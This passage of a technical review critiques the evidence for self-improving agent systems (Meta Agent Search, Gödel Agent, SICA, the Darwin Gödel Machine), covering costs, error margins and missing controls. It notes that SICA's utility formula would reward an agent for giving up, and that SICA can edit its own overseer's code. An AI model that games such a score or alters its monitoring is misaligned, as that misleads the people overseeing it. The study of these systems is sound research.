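They also counted the questions that at least one of 90 agents solved, which averaged 94% to 96%. This means little on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, because 90 agents guessing at random would almost certainly answer every question correctly at least once. On MGSM, where guessing rarely works, the cumulative agents together solved 89.1% of the questions and the parallel agents 95.3%. But 90 attempts by a single agent would also solve far more questions than one attempt, so these figures don't measure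 how much the variety of designs contributed.

To judge whether a designed agent is worth its cost, El and colleagues compared the cost per correct answer. Suppose the search costs $C_0$, the designed agent costs $c_d$ per question and answers a share $a_d$ correctly, and the best hand-made agent has cost $c_h$ and accuracy $a_h$. The two break even after

$$n = \frac{C_0}{\frac{a_d}{a_h}\,c_h - c_d}$$

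questions. For example, take a search that costs $300, a hand-made agent that gets 60% right at 10 cents per question, and a designed agent that gets 72% right at 11 cents. The designed agent is 1.2 times as accurate, so it would be worth 12 cents per question. It saves one cent each time and pays for itself after 30,000 questions. At 12 cents or more, it never would.

In the experiments, designed agents broke even only on DROP and MMLU in the parallel condition, after about 15,000 questions. In every other case, the hand-made agent stayed cheaper per correct answer at any scale. In the cumulative condition, each new design also costs more than the last because the prompt grows with the archive. Hu and colleagues put the cost of their own searches at about $300 for each of the four benchmarks and $500 for ARC.

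Cost per correct answer suits tasks where wrong answers are easy to recognise and discard. Where mistakes are expensive, a user might pay more for higher accuracy, and a designed agent could be worthwhile much sooner.

### Applying the search to the meta agent

Robeyns and colleagues say that Meta Agent Search is not self-improving, because the meta agent improves a separate agent instead of itself. None of the agents in its archive takes over as designer. They also object that the meta agent edits only one function, written in a language designed for expressing prompting schemes. This description is slightly too narrow, since the function can contain ordinary Python.

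Hu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Under future work, they note that the same method could improve the meta agent, since it is also an agent, and they call this "higher-order ADAS". The obstacle is cost, because scoring one candidate meta agent requires running a search with it and testing the agents it designs. At $300 per search, testing 30 candidates once each would cost $9,000 for a single benchmark, and the variation between repeated searches suggests that one run each would not be enough.

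A second difficulty is that anything added to improve the meta agent would itself be fixed. *Hyperagents*, which Clune co-authored, argues that adding a meta-meta agent only moves the problem up a level, and that adding further levels never removes it. The paper instead puts the task agent and the meta agent in one program that can edit all of its own code. The experiments still use a frozen model and, for the main results, a fixed rule for choosing which agent to modify. The authors say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

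### Grades

| Condition | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Not met | The meta agent's code, instructions and model stay the same |
| Persistence | Met, for designs only | Later designs reuse earlier ones, and finished agents work on other benchmarks |
| Generality | Partly met | Large gains on other mathematics and on DROP, but none on GPQA and mixed results on MMLU and with other models |
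| Autonomy | Partly met | The meta agent chooses each design and a fixed rule stores it, but people set the aim |
| Sustained returns | Not met | The designer is fixed, and seeing its earlier designs gave it no advantage |

A grader who counts the archive as part of the improver could raise the first grade to "partly met". That would not improve the grade for sustained returns, because in the parallel control condition the same designer did at least as well over the same number of iterations without its own past work.

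As evidence of persistence, Hu and colleagues offer their own reading of the ARC run, in which later designs reuse earlier ones. But GPT-4o's training data probably covered expert roles and feedback loops, so the model might have produced a similar design without the archive. Hu and colleagues also ran the finished agents on new questions, and these transfer experiments are firmer evidence of persistence.

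## Gödel Agent: rewriting code while it runs

Meta Agent Search cannot edit the program that designs its agents. Yin and colleagues built Gödel Agent to remove that restriction. It starts with a policy for answering questions and a procedure for improving that policy, and it can rewrite both while they run.

### How a running program replaces its own code

A running Python program keeps its functions in memory and looks up each one by name. It can also read a function's code and assign a different function to its name, which programmers call monkey patching. Every later call to that name runs the new function, with no restart.

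A patch can't change a loop that is already under way, and most agents work in a loop. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote Gödel Agent's main function so that it ends by calling itself. In simplified form:

```python
def evolve(agent, history):
    for action in agent.choose_actions(history):
        history.append(agent.execute(action))
    return agent.evolve(history)

Agent.evolve = better_evolve   # a monkey patch
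```

If an action in round 5 makes the patch in the last line, round 5 still finishes under the old code. When it then calls `agent.evolve`, Python looks up the new function and uses it to run round 6.

A language model chooses the actions, of which there are four basic kinds:

- `self_inspect` reads the agent's current code from memory, including the code that makes improvements.
- `interact` runs the current policy on validation questions and returns its score.
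- `self_update` replaces the policy, the improvement procedure or both with code that the model has written.
- `continue_improve` calls the main function again, which starts the next round.

The agent can add further actions. It also starts with four tools that Yin and colleagues describe as helpful but not strictly necessary: thinking before acting, running code, calling a language model, and handling errors. When an action fails, the error handler stops the sequence and passes the error message to the next round.

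The paper includes the agent's analysis from one round on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test. The policy at that point made a single model call, required an integer answer, and had scored 45% on the validation questions. The agent attributed the failures to missed reasoning steps, the integer requirement and confusion between languages. It planned to translate every question into English and add a second call to check the reasoning, but the best MGSM policy in the paper does neither.

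### No proof, and no rule for accepting a change

Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, Gödel Agent doesn't have to prove that a rewrite helps. It doesn't have to evaluate the rewrite either, although Srikanth and colleagues name evaluation as the substitute for proof in such systems. In the published algorithm, `self_update` overwrites the old code, and the model decides whether to evaluate the new version and whether to go back to an earlier one.

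Yin and colleagues write on their project page that "improvements are kept, regressions are rolled back", but the algorithm contains no such rule. The agent's instructions advise it to restore the original state if a bug persists, and the model often seems to have recovered from bad edits, but nothing forces it to.

Yin and colleagues cite Wang's formal work to support their claim that the agent can "theoretically make increasingly better modifications over time". Wang's system accepts a program only on the basis of a score that reflects what that program's successors can do. Gödel Agent measures accuracy on questions, and it can adopt a candidate without measuring anything, so Wang's argument doesn't apply to it.

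### Scores with their margins of error

GPT-4o did the analysis and rewriting, while GPT-3.5 ran the policies. Each benchmark had six separate runs of up to 30 rounds, all starting from chain of thought, a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step. The validation and test sets were the same sizes as Hu and colleagues'. The scores for Meta Agent Search and the hand-made agents come from their paper. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

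| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 64.2 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 90.5 ± 1.8 |
| MGSM (%) | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 2.0 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.4 ± 3.3 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 70.9 ± 3.1 | 87.9 ± 2.2 |
| GPQA (%) | 29.2 ± 3.1 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 34.9 ± 3.3 | 55.7 ± 3.1 |

Gödel Agent's only clear gain over Meta Agent Search is on MGSM, where it scores 10.8 points higher, with a margin of error of about 4.9 points. The two tie on MMLU and GPQA. The GPQA margins are probably too small, because they match what 830 different questions would give, but the test asked 166 questions five times each. If the repeats added no information, the margins would be about 7 points.

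The margins reported for DROP look suspiciously small, which casts doubt on the apparent small win there. A margin of 0.8 on 800 questions would require most individual scores to be close to the average, but F1 scores on single questions tend to be near 0 or 100. The unconstrained agent's margin on the same benchmark is more than twice as large, even though its scores are nearer the maximum, where scores usually vary less. If each system's margin were about 2, the difference of 1.5 would be a tie too.

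Some summaries of the results leave out these qualifications. The table on the project page omits the margins. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on agent scaffolds, also lists the four scores without them and repeats that the agent "outperforms all baselines".

Even Gödel Agent's lead on MGSM depends on which Meta Agent Search result it is compared with. Hu and colleagues' search from an empty archive beat Gödel Agent with 67.5%, while El and colleagues' later runs averaged only 41.2%. Yin and colleagues also ran Gödel Agent six times per benchmark and report the "best policies found", so their figures may be the best of six runs compared with a single search. Their runs were much cheaper, though. They put the cost of a complete 30-round process at about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search, so even six would cost about $90.

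The unconstrained scores are far higher mainly because the agent called stronger models, such as GPT-4o, to answer the questions. Yin and colleagues describe these calls as spontaneous and take them as a sign of the system's potential, although they had instructed the agent to use a language model to "gather insights, correct errors, and solve complex problems". Calling a better model is a sensible way to raise a score, but the gain is poor evidence of self-improvement, for the same reason that Yampolskiy excluded gains from extra hardware.

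### One technique with two very different scores

Gödel Agent's best MGSM policy sends the question to GPT-3.5, asks for five responses that reason step by step and verify each step, requires an integer, and returns the most common answer. This technique was already known as self-consistency, and a hand-made version in the paper's results table scores 28.2%, compared with 64.2% for Gödel Agent's version.

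An instruction to verify each step seems unlikely to add 36 points by itself. Requiring an integer may have helped more, since a correct answer with extra words could fail an automatic check. The two papers also use different code to call the model, which could affect how often its answers are in the right format. Format also seems to have mattered for the policy in the printed analysis, which already scored 45% on the validation questions with one call and an integer requirement, well above the 28% that the paper gives for chain of thought.

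If the agent discovered the integer requirement, it deserves credit for a modest but useful fix. If the requirement was in the starting policy, part of the apparent gain existed before any self-editing. Unlike the copied baselines, ordinary chain-of-thought and self-consistency baselines run inside Gödel Agent's own code on the same test questions would show how much the edits added.

The other final policies are also built from familiar parts. For DROP, GPT-3.5 answers five times each as a reasoning expert, a mathematician and a historian, and the policy combines the answers. The MMLU policy adds worked examples before a vote over five answers. One example is the placeholder question "Lorem Ipsum?", with the answer A.

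The printed code for the GPQA policy asks one "science professor" for five responses at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes the model give nearly the same response each time. Yin and colleagues call this policy "highly diverse", but a vote over such similar responses adds very little, which fits the tie on that benchmark.

### The human design prior

Yin and colleagues propose Gödel Agent "to eliminate the human design prior", meaning the assumptions that people build into an agent and it can't change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, accordingly describes the system as searching the full space of agent designs instead of a subset chosen by people.

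But the goal prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, suggests that the agent "explore techniques like" LLM Debate, Step-back Abstraction and the dynamic assignment of roles. In LLM Debate, several copies of a model argue over an answer, and in Step-back Abstraction, the model first states the general principle behind a question. All three are among the seven hand-made agents compared with Gödel Agent in the results table, and the DROP policy uses roles. Yet according to an appendix, the prompt has nothing to do with the downstream tasks and "merely encourages" the agent to improve itself.

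The prompt also includes engineering advice to analyse before acting, study low-scoring examples, check imports, and evaluate the policy only after a successful change. The agent should not change the interface of any function, which rules out some redesigns.

The tools that people supplied mattered too. On MGSM, the score fell from 64.2% to 49.4% without the error handler, and to 50.8% without the thinking step. Both are below the figure for Meta Agent Search. An agent free of human design would presumably have built good enough replacements for these parts. Removing the tool for running code lowered the score by 7.1 points, and removing the one for calling a model lowered it by 3.8. Yin and colleagues consider both of these drops minimal because the agent can write such functions itself. The 3.8-point drop is within the noise from the choice of test questions. The 7.1-point drop is larger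 than that noise, though it could still come from variation between runs.

A narrower version of the claim is sound. The prompt only suggests techniques, and the agent can ignore them, whereas Meta Agent Search's designer cannot alter its own procedure. Any language model also absorbs human ideas from its training data, so no such system could satisfy a literal reading of "eliminate". But Yin and colleagues invite that reading, and then recommend using "human priors" to design better optimisation modules in their list of future directions.

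### A hundred trials on MGSM

Yin and colleagues ran the optimisation on MGSM 100 times to see how often it fails, far more runs than most studies in this field report. Four per cent of the trials ended unexpectedly, usually because the agent had edited its improvement procedure and could no longer continue. The score dropped temporarily in 92% of trials, and the final policy was worse than the initial one in 14%.

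Frequent drops are to be expected when every edit takes effect untested. The paper prints a policy from the sixth round of one run, which Yin and colleagues present as a reflection of the agent's "comprehension of mathematical tasks". The policy makes no model calls. It collects the numbers in the question and looks for English keywords, although most MGSM questions aren't in English. It adds the numbers if it finds "total", subtracts for "less" and multiplies for "times". If it finds no keyword, it returns 0, so it would return 0 when asked how many pens are in three boxes of four.

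By round 20, the same run was calling GPT-3.5 again. A comment in the code describes the prompt it used as a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline". The prompt's worked examples contain a title, vague advice and an answer such as 20, but no question.

It is encouraging that 86% of trials finished no worse than they started despite such setbacks. But the paper doesn't give the spread of final scores, so a reader can't tell whether 64.2% is a typical result or a good one. With a 14% failure rate, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of six runs ends below its starting point, and reporting only the best run would hide that failure.

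A later system, *POLARIS*, adapts the idea to a small model with 7 billion parameters. It turns failures into general strategies, makes small patches to the policy that a person can review, and checks them more conservatively than Gödel Agent does before accepting them. The developers report consistent gains over the initial policy on MGSM, DROP, GPQA and a test of judging creative writing. Those patches change the policy, so the gains don't show whether an agent can usefully rewrite its improver.

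### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. Gödel Agent's first policy for this game used GPT-4 to generate the answer. After six failed attempts to improve that policy, the agent replaced the model call with a conventional search program, which solved every puzzle.

The program combines two of the numbers with one of the four operations, puts the result back with the remaining numbers, and repeats until one number is left. If that number isn't 24, it tries another sequence of steps. Four numbers allow only 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. The printed version returns its steps as a list, such as `(8 / 8) (7 - 1.0) (6.0 * 4) 24.0`, rather than the single expression the original prompt asked for. The scoring program presumably accepted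 this format.

The switch to search is the best example of the freedom the design allows. The goal prompt doesn't mention search, and an agent that could only rearrange model calls could not have made the switch. But the program the agent wrote only solves the Game of 24, and solving that puzzle better doesn't help the agent make its next improvement.

In other runs, the agent kept the model calls and added code to verify the answers, which raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Retrying with additional data raised it by more than 15. These runs also contain the paper's only specific examples of useful edits to the improver. The agent began to use an error-tracing library to analyse failures in more detail, added "parallel optimization capabilities", improved its logs and removed redundant code. The paper doesn't measure the effects of these edits or show the code for them, as all nine of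 its code listings are policies.

Yin and colleagues also tried four starting policies for this game, from a deliberately broken prompt to Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning. Better starting policies improved faster, while weaker ones gained more in total but never overtook Tree of Thoughts. They conclude that it is hard for the agent to "innovate beyond state-of-the-art algorithms" with current models.

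Yin and colleagues make much bolder claims on the project page than in the paper. They promise "novel strategies humans never conceived" and "continuous, compounding self-improvement", and cite a rise from 4% to 78% on the Game of 24. Nothing in the paper supports either promise. In its limitations section, they describe the experiments as a demonstration of feasibility, and warn that an agent may become too complex to understand itself as it adds code, and so lose the ability to improve.

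### Random sampling as the only control

To show that the gains were not luck, Yin and colleagues compared Gödel Agent with 30 independent GPT-4o samples that used the initial policy's prompts. The samples stayed at about 30% on MGSM, while Gödel Agent's score rose overall despite some dips.

The description is unclear about what varied between samples. If each one was another run of the initial policy, a flat line was inevitable. If GPT-4o wrote a new policy each time, the result suggests that feedback or building on earlier work helped. Either way, the result doesn't show that editing the improver helped, because an agent that could edit only its policy would also have had the feedback and the earlier work. Chen and colleagues recommend a null control that runs the same loop with shuffled feedback. That would at least have separated the value of the scores from the value of repeated rewriting.

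An experimenter could easily build a frozen-improver control by blocking patches to the main function and the code for its actions while leaving the policy editable. Yin and colleagues do not report running one. In their audit, Chen and colleagues list only one comparison related to the improver, the one with Meta Agent Search, and note that the two systems ran at different costs.

In a swap test, the early and late improvers would both have to start with an empty history as well as the same chain-of-thought policy. Gödel Agent keeps a growing record of its past attempts, so a late round may do better just because the model has more of this record to read.

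### Grades

| Condition | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Partly met | The agent edited its error analysis and other parts of its improver, but the paper neither prints nor measures the edits |
| Persistence | Met, for policies only | Later rounds and unseen test questions used the rewritten policies |
| Generality | Partly met | Gains carried over to unused questions from the same benchmark, with no test on other tasks or models |
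| Autonomy | Partly met | The agent chose its edits and whether to keep them, but people set the aim |
| Sustained returns | Not tested | No experiment compares the original improver with a later one |

Gödel Agent earns "partly met" on the first condition. Its design would meet the condition more fully than STOP's, because the agent can replace any part of its improver at any time, but only edits that actually happened count. The crashes are good evidence that some edits reached the improvement procedure, although those edits destroyed it. The useful edits in the Game of 24 mostly changed tools and workflow. The edit described as "parallel optimization" could mean that the agent began to try several rewrites at once, which would change the search procedure and justify "met". It could also mean only that the evaluations ran faster, so the lower grade applies.

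Changes to the improver lasted at most one run, because every benchmark started from the original agent. A monkey patch disappears when the program stops unless someone saves it. Unlike the STOP paper, the Gödel Agent paper reports no case of an improved improver going on to a second task.

Yin and colleagues point out that the same initial agent needed only a new description of the environment and its feedback to adapt to each of the four benchmarks. This is convenient and shows that the starting point is general, but it leaves open whether a policy evolved on mathematics would help with science questions. Yang similarly notes that the benchmark gains of self-editing agents don't by themselves establish improvement outside the tasks evaluated.

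*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) grades Gödel Agent on four criteria of its own and also rates it "partial" on each, partly because, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps no archive of codebases and no record of lineages. However, the paper's definition requires only that an AI process propose the changes and that later rounds can start from the versions it keeps, and Gödel Agent does both within a run. An archive would make it easier to recover from a bad edit, but a system can rewrite its own improver without one.

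## The Self-Improving Coding Agent: editing its own codebase

In SICA, the same agent solves the benchmark problems and edits the source code, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) points out. Unlike Gödel Agent, SICA edits files on disk, and each new version runs as a separate program, so a broken edit leaves the older versions intact.

### How an agent becomes the next improver

The system keeps an archive of every version's code and benchmark results. Each round has four steps:

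1. The newest agent attempts all the benchmark problems, and its results go into the archive.
2. A fixed rule picks the agent with the highest utility so far.
3. That agent reads the archive, chooses an improvement and makes it in a copy of its own code.
4. The edited copy becomes the newest agent.

In symbols,

$$A_{i+1} = A_{b}(A_{b}, H_i), \qquad b = \arg\max_{j \le i} U(A_j)$$

where $H_i$ is the archive after round $i$ and $b$ is the number of the best agent so far. $A_b$ appears twice, as the program that runs and as the text that it edits.

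Robeyns and colleagues published the log of a typical self-edit, which took about ten minutes. The main agent called a helper, the archive explorer, which compared earlier versions, looked at the benchmark problems with the best and worst results, and recommended a tool for summarising file changes. A second helper wrote the tool and its tests, then debugged the tool until it passed. A third tried to check the work by running the agent with the new tool, but the command timed out, so it tested the tool separately and reported success. The first demanding test of an edit is therefore the next round of benchmarks.

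### A score for accuracy, cost and time

The utility combines the share of a problem that the agent gets right, $p_{score}$, with the cost in dollars and the time in seconds:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{score} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{cost}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{time}}{300}\right)\right)$$

The system stops the agent after 300 seconds and halves $U$ if that happens.

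In one published log, an agent answered a mathematics problem in 250 seconds for $0.71. The cost term is 0.25 × 0.929, or 0.23, and the time term is 0.25 × 0.167, or 0.04. The agent therefore earned 0.5 + 0.23 + 0.04 = 0.77 if its answer was right, and still earned 0.27 if it was wrong.

Under these weights, an agent that gives up at once, having spent almost no money or time, earns nearly 0.5, while one that completes the task but runs out of time earns at most 0.375. The seed agent spent an average of $1.91 and 130 seconds per problem. At those averages, giving up would score higher than trying on any problem the agent had less than about a 31% chance of solving, and it solved only 17% of its SWE-bench problems. None of the reported edits taught the agent to give up, and its SWE-bench scores rose, but such an edit would have raised its utility.

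### The seed agent

The seed agent can open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and use a calculator. It also has a tool that extracts summary statistics from the archive. It can't change part of a file, so it has to rewrite the whole file even to correct one line.

The main agent has no tools for substantive work. It passes jobs to three kinds of sub-agent, for coding, general problem solving and reasoning. In the mathematics log, a reasoning agent devised a method, a problem solver produced an answer, and a coding agent wrote a script to check it, which gave a different answer. The main agent called another reasoning agent, which agreed with the script's answer. The main agent then submitted that answer.

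Sub-agents also save space in the model's context, the text it can read at once. Each sub-agent returns only a short result, and the system discards the rest of its text. Without sub-agents, the main agent would accumulate every file and error message from a self-edit, which can take around an hour.

Another language model, the overseer, runs alongside the others and looks for agents that are stuck or off task. It can send a message to a running agent or, after at least one warning, cancel it. In one example, the overseer cancelled a coding agent that kept failing to install a program and advised the parent agent to start another with clearer instructions. SICA is allowed to edit the overseer's code. Robeyns and colleagues also rely on people watching the agents through a web interface, but say this would clearly not be enough for a system that also updated its model's weights.

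Robeyns and colleagues call the seed agent "sophisticated" in their paper. Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, a copy of the project's documentation, describes a "minimal" agent that can "just about perform" the job of editing itself. Both descriptions are fair, since the seed agent has an elaborate organisation but crude editing tools.

### The 15-iteration run

The main run used 50 random problems from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench and two custom benchmarks. In the file-editing benchmark, the agent turns one version of a real file into the next and is scored on how close it gets. In the symbol-location benchmark, it finds where a project defines a function or variable. Robeyns and colleagues attribute the low scores on this benchmark partly to bad data, since some definitions are in libraries that were not installed.

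The run cost about $7,000, and very little of that went to editing, since the logged self-edit cost a little over $6. At the average of about $2 per problem, the SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench problems alone cost around $200 per round.

The table shows some of the 16 agents, with the seed as number 0. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by applying the utility formula to each agent's average results, with equal weight for the four benchmarks and no timeout penalty.

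| Agent | Edit | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Symbol location | Cost per problem | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% | $1.91 | 0.59 |
| 3 | Editing by differences between versions | 22% | 64% | 82% | 33% | $1.84 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for its own code | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% | $2.70 | 0.57 |
| 6 | Cleaner input to the editing tool | 37% | 64% | 96% | 31% | $2.21 | 0.62 |
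| 9 | Symbol locator | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% | $2.03 | 0.64 |
| 12 | Faster, hybrid symbol locator | 44% | 64% | 91% | 38% | $1.58 | 0.67 |
| 13 | Shorter descriptions of changes | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% | $1.66 | 0.63 |
| 14 | More selective code analysis in the locator | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% | $2.20 | 0.66 |
| 15 | Not listed | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% | $1.70 | 0.68 |

Agent 14 achieved the headline result, a rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench. The other final scores usually quoted with it (71%, 91% and 40%) come from agent 15, which scored 51% on SWE-bench. Agent 14 cost 15% more per problem than the seed and did slightly worse at locating symbols. Agent 15 is better evidence for the method because it beat the seed on all four benchmarks and was 11% cheaper and 12% faster.

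### What is larger than the noise

By the coin-flip formula, the 36-point rise on SWE-bench is about four standard errors if the two scores are independent. Choosing the highest of 16 scores exaggerates the gain somewhat. A more cautious comparison uses averages, which rose from about 18% for the first four agents to about 45% for the last seven. That 27-point gain on these problems is still far too large to be luck.

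The LiveCodeBench gain, by contrast, was six points on 50 problems, which is less than one standard error. The last seven agents averaged 66%, compared with 65% for the seed agent. These data are as consistent with no improvement as with the "subtle" improvement that Robeyns and colleagues describe.

Each of the 50 problems is either solved or not, so every SWE-bench score in the table should be an even percentage. But the scores include 17%, 47% and 53%. Perhaps some problems went unscored in some rounds, which would make the noise in the scores slightly larger.

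Most changes in SWE-bench score from one agent to the next mean little, since 11 of the 15 are eight points or less, under one standard error. Agents 12, 13 and 14 scored 44%, 27% and 53%, but agent 14 was probably an edited version of agent 12, not agent 13. The system always edits the best agent so far, which by the estimated utilities was agent 12. This fits the list of edits, in which agent 14's edit refines a tool that agent 12 introduced. If agent 12 was the parent, the change from parent to child was from 44% to 53%, about one standard error, and agent 13 was an abandoned branch.

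The same estimates suggest a line of descent from the seed through agents 1, 3, 6, 9, 10 and 12 to agent 15. Their SWE-bench scores are 17%, 14%, 22%, 37%, 47%, 46%, 44% and 51%, which rise much more smoothly than the scores in the full table. Several choices along the way were too close to settle with rough estimates, so the true line may differ. They were probably close for the system too, since the estimated utilities of agents 10, 12 and 15 are within about 0.01 of each other, and noise in the benchmark scores could easily have changed the order.

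### The edits behind the gains

Robeyns and colleagues list the first 14 edits. The clearest success is agent 9's symbol locator, which finds definitions by parsing Python code into a syntax tree instead of searching the text. Symbol-location scores averaged 32% up to agent 8 and 39% from agent 9 onwards. SWE-bench scores also rose, averaging 33% for agents 4 to 8 and 45% afterwards. This makes sense, since fixing a bug in a large project starts with finding the relevant code. Robeyns and colleagues note that the tool may have benefited from the benchmarks being mostly in Python.

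The better editing tools probably helped too, but it is hard to tell which ones did. Agent 1 received a "smart editor" that chooses among editing methods, and agent 3 received an editor based on differences between versions. The average file-editing score rose only from 82% to 91% over the run, because the seed agent could already edit files correctly, though slowly.

The 16-point jump on SWE-bench at agent 4 has no obvious cause. Its edit simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain, which should not help it fix bugs in other projects. Judging by the estimated utilities, agents 4, 5 and 6 were all edits of agent 3, and they scored 38%, 30% and 37%. Agent 3's new editing tool may already have raised its true ability to about that level, and it may have scored only 22% through bad luck. If so, matching each edit with the next change in the score would credit the wrong edit.

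At agent 10, an edit that sends file-editing jobs straight to the right sub-agent coincided with a fall in average time from 126 to 107 seconds. Agent 13's edit was supposed to save tokens, the units of text a model processes, but average use rose from 0.26 to 0.29 million tokens per problem, and the SWE-bench score fell by 17 points.

### Poor ideas and path dependence

Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get the agent to think of new and feasible improvements by itself. The agent spends a long time implementing a bad idea and then has to run every benchmark to find out that it doesn't help. The failure stays in the archive as an example of what to avoid. During a run, the agent could fixate on an early idea, such as caching open files.

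The successful run has the same tendency. Ten of the 14 listed edits concern editing files or describing changes to them, three concern locating symbols, and one is a tool for summarising code. The home-made benchmarks cover the first two groups. File editing was a sensible place to start, but the agent was still working on it at agent 13, even though the seed had already scored 82%.

None of the listed edits changes how the agent gets its ideas, which matters for recursion. SICA could have improved the archive explorer, which reads past results and recommends what to do next. A version that drafted and compared several proposals before writing any code might have avoided some expensive mistakes.

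### Little gain on mathematics and science questions

In a second experiment, SICA started again from a seed agent and optimised itself on mathematics questions from AIME 2024 and science questions from GPQA Diamond. Its additions over ten versions included a geometry specialist, an independent checker and a symbolic calculator, but the average score hardly changed.

Robeyns and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that the models were already so good at these questions that scaffolding could add little. They report that o3-mini, the model behind the reasoning sub-agent, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond when it works alone at a high reasoning setting. Its average is 83%, compared with 76% for the agent system. In the logs, the main agent often just handed the question to the reasoning agent, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some added components interrupted o3-mini's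 own reasoning.

Saturation doesn't fully explain these numbers. If o3-mini alone can reach 83%, a scaffold that only passes it the question and returns its answer should score above 76%, but the search didn't find one. The cost and time terms in the utility may have discouraged long reasoning, or the published o3-mini scores may come from more favorable conditions. Either way, SICA could have improved here but mostly added complexity.

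The contrast with SWE-bench still suggests which scaffold edits help. A tool that finds code or edits part of a file does something the model can't easily do by thinking harder, while an instruction to reason systematically adds little to a model trained to do that. Robeyns and colleagues conclude that scaffold edits help most on long tasks that require the model to act as well as think.

### A partial rerun and the public code

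In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) came closest to an outside replication of SICA. They kept its rule of always editing the best agent so far but used the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed agent and newer models. On 60 SWE-bench problems, with GPT-5 making the edits and GPT-5 mini solving the tasks, the score rose from 40% to 50%, a gain of about one standard error. On Polyglot, with two open-weight models, it rose from 20.3% to 25.4%.

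The SWE-bench run broke down after 360 of a planned 800 evaluations, enough for six agents to attempt every problem. After that, the system repeatedly produced requests too long for the model to process. The improver can consult the entire history, which grows every round, so the history may have made the requests too long. SICA's original sub-agents, which return short results and discard the rest, might have prevented this. The experiment therefore tests the selection rule with another agent and provides less evidence about SICA's own code.

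The original figures have not changed. Robeyns and colleagues presented the work at an ICLR workshop in 2025, and the workshop abstract reports the same rise from 17% to 53% as the later version of the paper. The documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms mentions no corrections, but it lists reducing the variance between runs as future work. SourcePulse's undated tracking page for the project, *self_improving_coding_agent*, lists the last code change as 11 months old.

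### Grades

| Condition | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Partly met | Edits changed the improver's tools and workflow, but not its search procedure |
| Persistence | Met | Later agents built on earlier edits and used them on benchmarks and on their own code |
| Generality | Not tested | Every score comes from problems that also guided the selection |
| Autonomy | Partly met | The agent chose its edits and a fixed rule chose the best version, but people set the aim |
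| Sustained returns | Not tested | The only evidence is the score over time |

SICA gets a lower grade than STOP for meta-level change, although its design seems to deserve "met" because the improver can edit its entire codebase. Almost all the edits in this run were to tools, and one changed how the main agent assigns work. The rule for choosing the next improver stayed fixed because, in the repository, the program that runs the loop is outside the agent's folder. STOP's improver is far smaller, but it gets the higher grade because GPT-4 rewrote its search procedure.

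The logged self-edit is direct evidence that SICA's edits reached the improver. In it, the coding agent repeatedly changed parts of files with a tool called `diff_patch_edit`. The seed could only overwrite whole files, so an earlier round had presumably added this tool, and the agent was now using it on its own code. This also supports the grade for persistence.

The four benchmarks are weak evidence of generality because all of them contributed to the utility. The archive explorer also shows the improver which problems went worst, so its edits can target particular problems in the set. Zhou and colleagues warn that reusing problems in this way can make adaptation to the test look like general progress. The mathematics and science experiment has the same weakness, because SICA optimised itself on those questions too. Running the seed and agent 15 on the other 450 SWE-bench Verified problems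 would have been a simple but expensive check, costing around $1,800 at about $2 per problem for each agent.

On autonomy, people set SICA's goals in this run by choosing the benchmarks, the weights in the utility function and the time limit. They also prompted the agent to create the two home-made benchmarks, which Robeyns and colleagues see as a sign that SICA could write its own tests in future.

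Better editing tools plausibly make SICA better at editing itself, because changing its own code is also a programming job, and this is the main attraction of using one agent for both roles. But the same tools would raise the benchmark scores even if they did not improve the next edit, and the seed scored low partly because of the five-minute limit. Chen and colleagues treat accumulation, a rise in scores over successive rounds, as a separate claim from a gain in the improver. SICA's curve is relevant only to accumulation, and even there they would ask for scores on problems the loop had not used.

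Robeyns and colleagues do not report a frozen-improver control, in which the seed agent would make all 15 edits, always to the best version so far, while the newer versions only solved benchmark problems. This control would have been straightforward to run and would have cost about another $7,000, because most of the budget goes on benchmarks. A convincing comparison would need several runs of each kind.

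## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a branching archive of self-editing agents

SICA always edits its best agent so far, so a lucky score can misdirect the whole search. The Darwin Gödel Machine can go back to any working agent in its archive, so its lineages form a tree. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from biological evolution and from research on open-ended search, which keeps mediocre but unusual solutions because some later lead to much better ones.

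### How a new agent enters the archive

The archive starts with one human-written agent that has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views, creates and overwrites files, but like SICA's seed agent it can't change just part of a file. Each iteration then produces one new agent:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
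2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds the feature to its own code. The result is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. The system discards it if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code.
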